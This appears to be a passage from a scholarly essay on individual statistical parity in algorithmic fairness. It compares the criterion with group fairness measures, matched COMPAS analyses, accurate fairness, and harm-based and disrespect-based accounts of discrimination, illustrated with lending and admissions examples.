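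Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, proposes using the reverse operation to resolve the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity, which requires positive predictions to be correct equally often in each group. An analyst first matches members of the two groups with similar features, then compares error rates in the matched sample. But matching on recorded features would not resolve the conflict in the cell with different default rates. A lender that approved everyone there would satisfy equalized odds but violate predictive parity, because 90% of approved applicants in group A and 80% in group B would repay. Matching can resolve the conflict only if the matched features also account for the difference in outcomes.

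Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, tried this with COMPAS, the tool at the center of the ProPublica dispute. They drew 1,000 pairs of Black and white defendants with the same sex, age, number of prior convictions and charge, and counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

| Gap between Black and white defendants | All 8,732 records | Matched pairs |
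|---|---|---|
| Share with a score of 5 or more | 24 points | 9 points |
| False positive rate | 22 points | 8 points |
| False negative rate | 20 points | 6 points |
| Share of positive predictions that were correct | 5 points | 3 points |

In the matched sample, both groups have the same mix of the four features, so the remaining 9 points come entirely from differences within cells. COMPAS therefore did not satisfy parity given those features in this sample. This doesn't show that COMPAS used race, because its scores also depend on other information about defendants. The sample is also unusual, since some records appear up to seven times and 51% of the matched defendants had no prior convictions, compared with 29% in the full data.

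### Requiring the prediction to be correct

Li, Wu and Su (2022), in *Accurate Fairness*, combine equal treatment within a cell with accuracy in a more demanding way. Let f be a deterministic rule, and consider a person with features x, sensitive attribute a and true outcome y. The rule satisfies "accurate parity" for that person if

y = f(x, a) = f(x, a′)

for every other value a′ of the sensitive attribute. The rule has to predict the person's outcome correctly, and it has to give the same answer for anyone with the same features. Their main criterion, accurate fairness, is looser. It still requires the correct answer for the person, but allows the answer for a counterpart with attribute a′ to differ from y by up to a fixed multiple of the distance between the two people.

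If accurate parity holds for everyone in a cell, individual parity holds there too. But no rule can satisfy accurate parity for everyone in the cell with different default rates, because some people in it default and others repay. If the lender predicts that everyone will repay, it satisfies accurate parity for the 85% who do. Li and colleagues call a prediction "true fair" if it is correct and would not change with the sensitive attribute, and "false fair" if it would not change but is wrong. The other 15% of the lender's predictions are false fair, and individual parity doesn't distinguish them from the true fair ones.

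Li and colleagues also prove that accurate parity implies statistical parity and equal error rates over a set of people and their counterparts. The proof assumes that counterparts have the same true outcome. The set also contains every value of the sensitive attribute for each combination of features, so all groups have the same mix of features, as in a matched sample. Neither condition usually holds among real applicants.

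Their training method creates such a set by adding copies of each person in the data with every other value of the sensitive attribute, S. It labels the copies with the person's own outcome and trains the model on all the copies together. Because S is then unrelated to both features and outcomes, using it does little to improve the model's predictions. In tests with neural networks on three standard datasets, the share of predictions that would not change with S rose from 93% to 99% on average, and the true fair share rose from 83% to 87%. A blind model would automatically reach 100% on the first measure. The average gap in statistical parity fell from 4.5 to 0.3 percentage points in the expanded data but rose from 10.5 to 11.1 in the original data.

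Li and colleagues also applied the method to hotel bookings from the travel company Ctrip, treating six measures of customers' consumption habits as sensitive. The trained models gave 93% of customers a prediction that did not depend on those habits, but only 63% received one that was also correct.

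## Whether equal treatment of people with equal features is fair

A rule can treat two people with the same features alike and still be wrong about both. Someone who calls such a rule fair must hold that fairness depends on how people are treated relative to one another, not on whether each decision is correct. The best argument for individual statistical parity starts from that idea.

### A complaint that points to someone else

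Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (2025), imagine a university that rejects an applicant, who then studies at a similar university and graduates with distinction. The later success suggests that the first university made a mistake, but it doesn't establish unfairness, since the university may have made the same mistake about everyone with that record. The applicant has a better complaint if a friend from the same school got in with lower grades and test scores. Ben-David and colleagues therefore hold that a decision about one person can be right or wrong on its own, but is fair or unfair only in comparison with decisions about other people.

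Under individual statistical parity, a young applicant whom the mortgage bank refuses can complain that an experienced applicant with the same file got a loan. She doesn't need to know the bank's acceptance rates, prove that she would repay or dispute the bank's view of what makes a good borrower. The bank can defend the difference only by citing her age or something it didn't record.

Her complaint also appeals to consistency. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, describes the legal ideal that judges who hear identical cases under the same statutes and precedents ought to reach the same conclusion. As Binns notes, most models are consistent in a narrow sense, because the same input always produces the same output. But if the input includes the sensitive attribute S, two applicants with otherwise identical files but different values of S are different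 inputs, so a consistent model can give them different answers, which individual statistical parity rules out.

Under ordinary statistical parity, a rejected applicant cannot prove a violation by pointing to one other person who was treated differently. Ben-David and colleagues argue that what they call the k-finite evidence property separates individual notions of fairness from group ones. A fairness notion has this property if every violation can be proved from the treatment of at most k people, whatever the rule decides about everyone else. Two people are enough for the pairwise condition, but no fixed number is enough for statistical parity, because other decisions can always restore the balance. For example, a bank that accepted ten experienced applicants and refused ten young ones may also have refused ten other experienced applicants and accepted ten other young ones.

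Individual statistical parity has the property, with k = 2, for any deterministic rule that reads only X and S. Such a rule gives the same decision to everyone in the same group with the same features. If it treats two people with the same features differently, they must be in different groups, and those groups' rates for people with these features will differ regardless of what the rule decides about anyone else.

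The complaint proves that the bank treated two people differently, but not that either should have got a loan, so the bank can answer it by refusing both. Suppose 100 people have the same file, and the bank approves the only one from group A and refuses the 99 from group B. All 99 can complain, and the bank can end every complaint by refusing the one person it approved, which leaves that person worse off and nobody better off. Ben-David and colleagues discuss a similar case for the pairwise condition. They think an individual notion of fairness should identify who was mistreated, for example by ranking approval above refusal. Neither the pairwise condition nor individual statistical parity includes such a ranking.

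### Which likenesses count

Westen argues in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that "treat like cases alike" has no content of its own, because values from outside the maxim have to determine which people and treatments are alike. Once we have those values, the maxim adds nothing. Westen also argues that talk of equality leads to confusion and errors of logic, and recommends giving it up.

In discussing algorithms, Binns raises the problem that the maxim "treat like cases alike" doesn't justify ignoring protected characteristics when comparing people. Applicants from two protected groups count as similar only if the comparison leaves out those characteristics. A college that regarded race as a relevant difference could also claim to follow the maxim.

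Kamishima's criterion avoids the charge of emptiness because it specifies which similarities count, namely everything in X and nothing in S. But Kamishima assumes, without arguing for it, that the maxim excludes S. Binns looks for a justification in luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust when they result from bad luck instead of free choices. Nobody chooses their race, so race should not determine who gets a loan. The same argument also counts against using features that the criterion allows, because nobody chooses their parents' wealth, and that can affect almost everything in X.

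The charge that the maxim is superfluous is harder to answer. Suppose a bank wants to lend only to people who will repay, but mistakenly lends to an experienced applicant who won't. A young applicant with the same file then applies. The bank's policy gives it a reason to refuse, but its treatment of the first applicant gives it a reason to approve. Peters, in *Equality Revisited* (1997), agrees with Westen that the traditional maxim is a tautology, meaning only that people entitled to equal treatment are entitled to equal treatment. But Peters also identifies a non-tautological principle, that the way one person has been treated is itself a reason to treat a similar person the same way. Individual statistical parity works like this second principle. It links the decisions about two groups without fixing either decision, so it can't restate what each applicant deserves.

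If a bank approved an undeserved loan because of the applicant's race, many people would say that the next applicant has a claim to one too. Few would say so if the bank approved it only because a clerk pressed the wrong key. The inequality is the same in both cases, so the different judgments suggest that people object mainly to the influence of race, as Westen would expect.

### Two readings of a score gap

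Someone who accepts excluding S may still object that the features X already reflect injustice. Binns considers a college where applicants from group A have lower test scores than applicants from group B and are less likely to graduate. The gap may be structural, because members of group A have to make greater sacrifices to reach the same score and face more obstacles after admission. Or it may result from choice, because members of group B face no less adversity but spend more time on their applications and study harder.

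Binns matches each reading with one individual measure and one group measure:

| What the college believes about the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| It reflects personal choices | Compare applicants by their raw scores | Equal calibration |
| It reflects unjust structures | Compare scores adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

Equal calibration requires a predicted chance of graduating to be equally reliable in both groups, so it allows for a real difference in graduation rates. The readings resemble two worldviews that Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian distinguished in 2016, "What You See Is What You Get" and "We're All Equal". Binns concludes that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle. They conflict when a college takes one measure from each row, because the two measures rest on incompatible beliefs about the applicants.

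Benítez-Peña and colleagues seem to disagree with Binns, since they write that the incompatibilities between group and individual fairness are not merely technical and reflect deeper normative tensions. But Binns also traces the conflict to moral disagreement, and denies only that individual fairness always belongs on one side of that disagreement. This denial relies on a metric that a designer can adjust for group membership. Individual statistical parity given raw scores can't be adjusted in this way, so it belongs in the first row. A college that accepted the structural reading would have no reason to adopt this form of parity, because on that reading two applicants with the same score are not really alike.

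A defender can reply that the criterion prohibits adjustments for group membership but not for recorded hardship. In another of Binns's examples, two people have the same exam score, but one took the exam in a second language and so may be more able or have worked harder. If the college records first language, these applicants have different features, and the criterion allows it to prefer the one who took the exam in a second language. The college could also record whether applicants paid for test preparation. Such a policy would help disadvantaged members of group B and give no advantage to privileged members of group A. It works less well for a hardship that comes with group membership itself, such as racism, and some of the added features may be proxies for S.

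Recording more doesn't help when the records are biased. Binns describes a bank whose clerks have been more lenient about repayment deadlines for men than for women. Suppose a man and a woman each pay a week late, and the clerk overlooks his delay but records hers. Their files now differ, so the criterion compares her with men whose delays were serious enough for a clerk to record, rather than with him. The bank can satisfy the criterion and still treat women more harshly than men for the same conduct.

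Someone might also argue that a lender or college isn't responsible for correcting injustices that arose elsewhere. Binns regards the extent of that responsibility as a contested political question. Eva mentions the view that an algorithm can fairly give a disadvantaged group worse risk scores, but that the people who use those scores should give the group preferential treatment. A college that took this view could require individual statistical parity in its predictions but not in its admissions.

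### Whether a cell is an individual

The name "individual fairness" suggests that a decision maker should judge each person on their own merits. Binns calls this ideal individual justice and traces it to Aristotle's remark that we cannot deal rightly with some matters, including human behavior, in general terms. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the US Supreme Court appealed to respect for "the unique personality each of us possesses".

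A predictive model generalizes from other people, even if the features it uses are very detailed. It gives an applicant a low score because earlier borrowers with the same features defaulted. Binns therefore describes individual fairness as a kind of group generalization, in which each group consists of people with identical features.

The description suits individual statistical parity even better than the pairwise condition, because each cell is a group and the formula compares rates within it. This matters when a lender draws lots or relies on interviews. If it approves an experienced applicant and refuses a young one with the same file, that no longer proves a violation. The lender may also have refused another experienced applicant and approved another young one with that file, which would make both groups' approval rates 50%. The criterion then lacks the finite evidence property, as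 statistical parity does. If an auditor could read each applicant's chance of approval from the software, two people would again be enough to prove a violation, but the applicants see only the outcomes.

In a brief remark, Ben-David and colleagues place Kamishima's individual criteria closer to non-comparative justice, in which the treatment of other people is irrelevant. The remark follows their argument that, for a criterion such as equalized odds, only a wrong decision about a person can prove unfairness to that person. The classification doesn't suit individual statistical parity, because a violation requires decisions about people from at least two groups.

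*Exploring Desiderata for Individual Fairness* (2024) addresses the distinction between individual and group notions of fairness by listing properties that an individual notion ought to have. Some of these properties are mutually exclusive, so no criterion can have them all, and lacking one does not by itself disqualify a criterion. The paper also criticizes the Lipschitz form of individual fairness. One concern, raised by Ben-David and colleagues, is that when people's features vary continuously over a connected region, a yes-or-no rule can satisfy a Lipschitz condition only by giving everyone the same answer. Individual statistical parity avoids this problem because it allows cutoffs.

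The objection from individual justice applies more to predictive rules than to individual statistical parity, which doesn't require everyone in a cell to get the same answer. A loan officer could interview all the applicants and decide each case on its own circumstances, and the criterion would hold as long as approvals within each cell were independent of group. But case-by-case decisions can also violate the criterion. If the officer approves exactly the applicants with secure jobs, approvals will depend on group in any cell where such jobs are more common in one group.

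The lender could restore parity by adding job security to the records, but Räz objects that once the records are detailed enough for each to be unique, every rule satisfies parity. Binns suggests that people who want individual justice should reconsider whether to use machine learning for such decisions at all.

### Similar groups instead of similar people

Eva defends a group criterion called base rate tracking, and argues that the pairwise condition is closely related to it. The criterion applies to risk scores, and requires

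average score of group 1 − average score of group 0 = base rate of group 1 − base rate of group 0.

The mortgage bank's base rates of repayment are 33% for experienced applicants and 10% for young ones, so its average predicted probability of repayment should be about 23 points higher for experienced applicants.

This equation requires the gap in average scores to be no larger than the gap in base rates, and also no smaller. The first requirement applies the pairwise condition to groups instead of people, so the less two groups differ, the less differently a rule may treat them. The second requires a rule to treat different groups differently, which the pairwise condition never requires for people. Eva finds the second requirement at least as compelling as the first, and says that if women reoffended much less often than men, it would be manifestly unfair to predict similar rates for both.

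Eva prefers the group version because groups have an obvious measure of similarity, the difference between their base rates. A single person has no base rate or error rate, so the pairwise condition needs a similarity metric from elsewhere. A weakness of the group version is that base rate tracking can't detect when an algorithm swaps the scores of a well-qualified and a poorly qualified member of the same group, because the group's average doesn't change. Eva accepts this but replies that other group criteria, such as equal error rates, would reveal the problem in many realistic cases where swaps are common.

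Eva says individuals lack base rates. Individual statistical parity partly supplies them, because a cell with enough people in it has base rates. A designer could therefore require base rate tracking within each cell. If both groups in a cell default at the same rate, base rate tracking and individual parity both require equal average scores. If 10% of group A and 20% of group B default, base rate tracking requires average scores that differ by 10 points, but individual parity requires identical scores.

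Eva's example about women can therefore become an objection to individual parity. If women reoffend less often than men with the same file, a score that ignores sex gives both the same risk and so overstates the women's risk. A defender of the criterion could reply that a person's score should not depend on the conduct of others of the same sex. That position is reasonable but hard to limit to sex, because the defender still lets a person's score depend on the conduct of others with the same age and criminal record.

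### A definition or a warning sign

Fleisher argues that the pairwise condition can't be the definition of fairness. In one counterexample, a college's software recommends rejecting every applicant. In another, the designers of a risk score raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no good reason. Both systems satisfy the pairwise condition. The college's software also satisfies individual statistical parity, and so does the risk score if it did before the increase. The people affected could reasonably object, even though none of them can point to someone with the same features who was treated better.

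If fairness concerns only how people are treated relative to one another, these systems are unjust in some other way. This view preserves the criterion by making fairness a smaller part of justice, so an organization can't defend a decision as just merely because everyone with the same features received it.

Fleisher also objects that the pairwise condition is circular as a definition of fairness, because choosing a metric requires prior judgments about which differences it is fair to count. Individual statistical parity needs fewer such judgments, but someone must still decide which attributes are sensitive before applying it, and that decision is itself a judgment about fairness.

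Fleisher also objects that some values have no common measure. An admissions committee is choosing between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Their grades and test scores are equal, and the committee can't decide. Claire then retakes the test and scores 20 points higher, but the committee still can't decide, which seems reasonable. A metric would have to put Bridget very close to both of Claire's applications, but put a noticeable distance between the two applications. This violates the triangle inequality, because the distance between Claire's applications would be greater than the sum of their distances to Bridget. Individual statistical parity avoids the problem because it needs no metric. Bridget and Claire have different features, so the criterion allows the committee to choose either, but doesn't help it decide.

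Fleisher concludes that treating similar people similarly is at most a necessary condition of fairness. A clear violation is evidence that something is wrong, but compliance is weaker evidence of fairness, which other findings, such as an unexpected disparity between groups, can override. Compliance with individual statistical parity is even weaker evidence, because every blind rule achieves it. Not everyone agrees that the criterion is necessary, either. Someone who thinks that a college may add points to the scores of a disadvantaged group will regard some violations as fair.

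### Harm and disrespect

Lippert-Rasmussen's *The badness of discrimination* (2006) contrasts two accounts of what makes discrimination wrong. On the harm-based account, when discrimination is bad, it is bad because it makes people worse off. On the disrespect-based account, it is bad even if it harms nobody, because it presupposes that some people have a lower moral status than they actually have. Lippert-Rasmussen defends the first and criticizes the second. Kamishima connects the harm-based account with utilitarianism and the disrespect-based account with Kantianism.

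The harm-based account needs a baseline, since a person can only be worse off compared with some alternative. The baseline could be what would have happened without the discrimination, or what the person would have had in a just outcome. Kamishima links the first baseline to counterfactual fairness and the second to criteria based on association, such as statistical parity and individual statistical parity.

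Kamishima gives two reasons for thinking that fair machine learning addresses harm. One is that some people consider it disrespectful to represent a person by numbers, which would rule out using machine learning on people. This makes the disrespect-based account inconvenient but doesn't count against it, and someone can hold that account without objecting to every use of numbers. The other reason is that researchers designed fairness techniques to meet legal concepts related to harm, such as gross statistical disparity and "but-for" causation. The link to harm is clearest for statistical disparity, which concerns results. But-for causation concerns whether a decision would have been the same without the attribute, which could matter on both the harm-based and disrespect-based accounts.

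A ban on using S might seem to express the disrespect-based account better, since it concerns how an organization makes decisions and not only the results. Four cases test this idea:

| Case | Individual statistical parity | Ban on using S | Harm | Disrespect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software would refuse young people with top incomes, but none apply | Holds | Broken | None | Plausibly yes |
| A bank approves experienced applicants on heads and young ones on tails | Holds | Broken | None | None |
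| A lender with no data on race refuses certain neighborhoods to avoid one racial group | Holds | Kept | Yes | Yes |
| A college adds points to a disadvantaged group's scores | Fails if X includes the original scores | Broken | To some applicants in other groups | Not necessarily |

The ban agrees with the disrespect-based account in the first case, where individual parity misses the problem. But as a precaution against disrespect, it is too strict when it prohibits the harmless coin toss and too lenient when it permits the deliberate exclusion of neighborhoods. It gets these cases wrong because disrespect depends on a decision maker's reasons, which a list of the model's inputs may not reveal.

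According to Lippert-Rasmussen, whom Kamishima quotes, the harm-based account implies a moral symmetry between discriminating against someone and discriminating in their favor, while the disrespect-based account does not. Individual statistical parity is also symmetrical, since a gap of 20 points within a cell is the same violation whichever group it favors. In this respect, it suits the harm-based account, which Kamishima adopts. The ban is symmetrical too, so it again fails to match the disrespect-based account.

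Individual statistical parity still tracks harm only approximately. Lippert-Rasmussen (2020) describes a fuller version of the account, in which the wrongness of discrimination depends on welfare, priority for people who are worse off and what people deserve, so two harms of the same size can differ in importance. Fleisher considers a university that favors white applicants morally very different from one that favors Black applicants to correct for disadvantage. The fuller account could distinguish these cases, but individual statistical parity can't if the gaps within cells are equally large.

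A lender can violate the criterion without leaving anyone worse off. Suppose it refuses an applicant because of her group, and she would have defaulted on the loan and lost her house. The refusal may have left her better off. A lender can also restore parity by refusing everyone who shares a given set of features, which harms the people it would otherwise have approved.

The disrespect-based account also has difficulties. In *No Disrespect*, Thomsen argues that, on its most charitable version, discrimination is bad when the discriminator gives too little weight to reasons grounded in the victims' moral status. A model has no attitudes toward anyone's moral status, so on this version the fault would lie with the people who design or use it. Thomsen also argues that the intuitions behind the account can be explained by the way disrespect reflects badly on the discriminator's character. The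 designers of software that would refuse young people with top incomes would then deserve criticism for their attitude, even though the software has not yet done anything bad to anyone.
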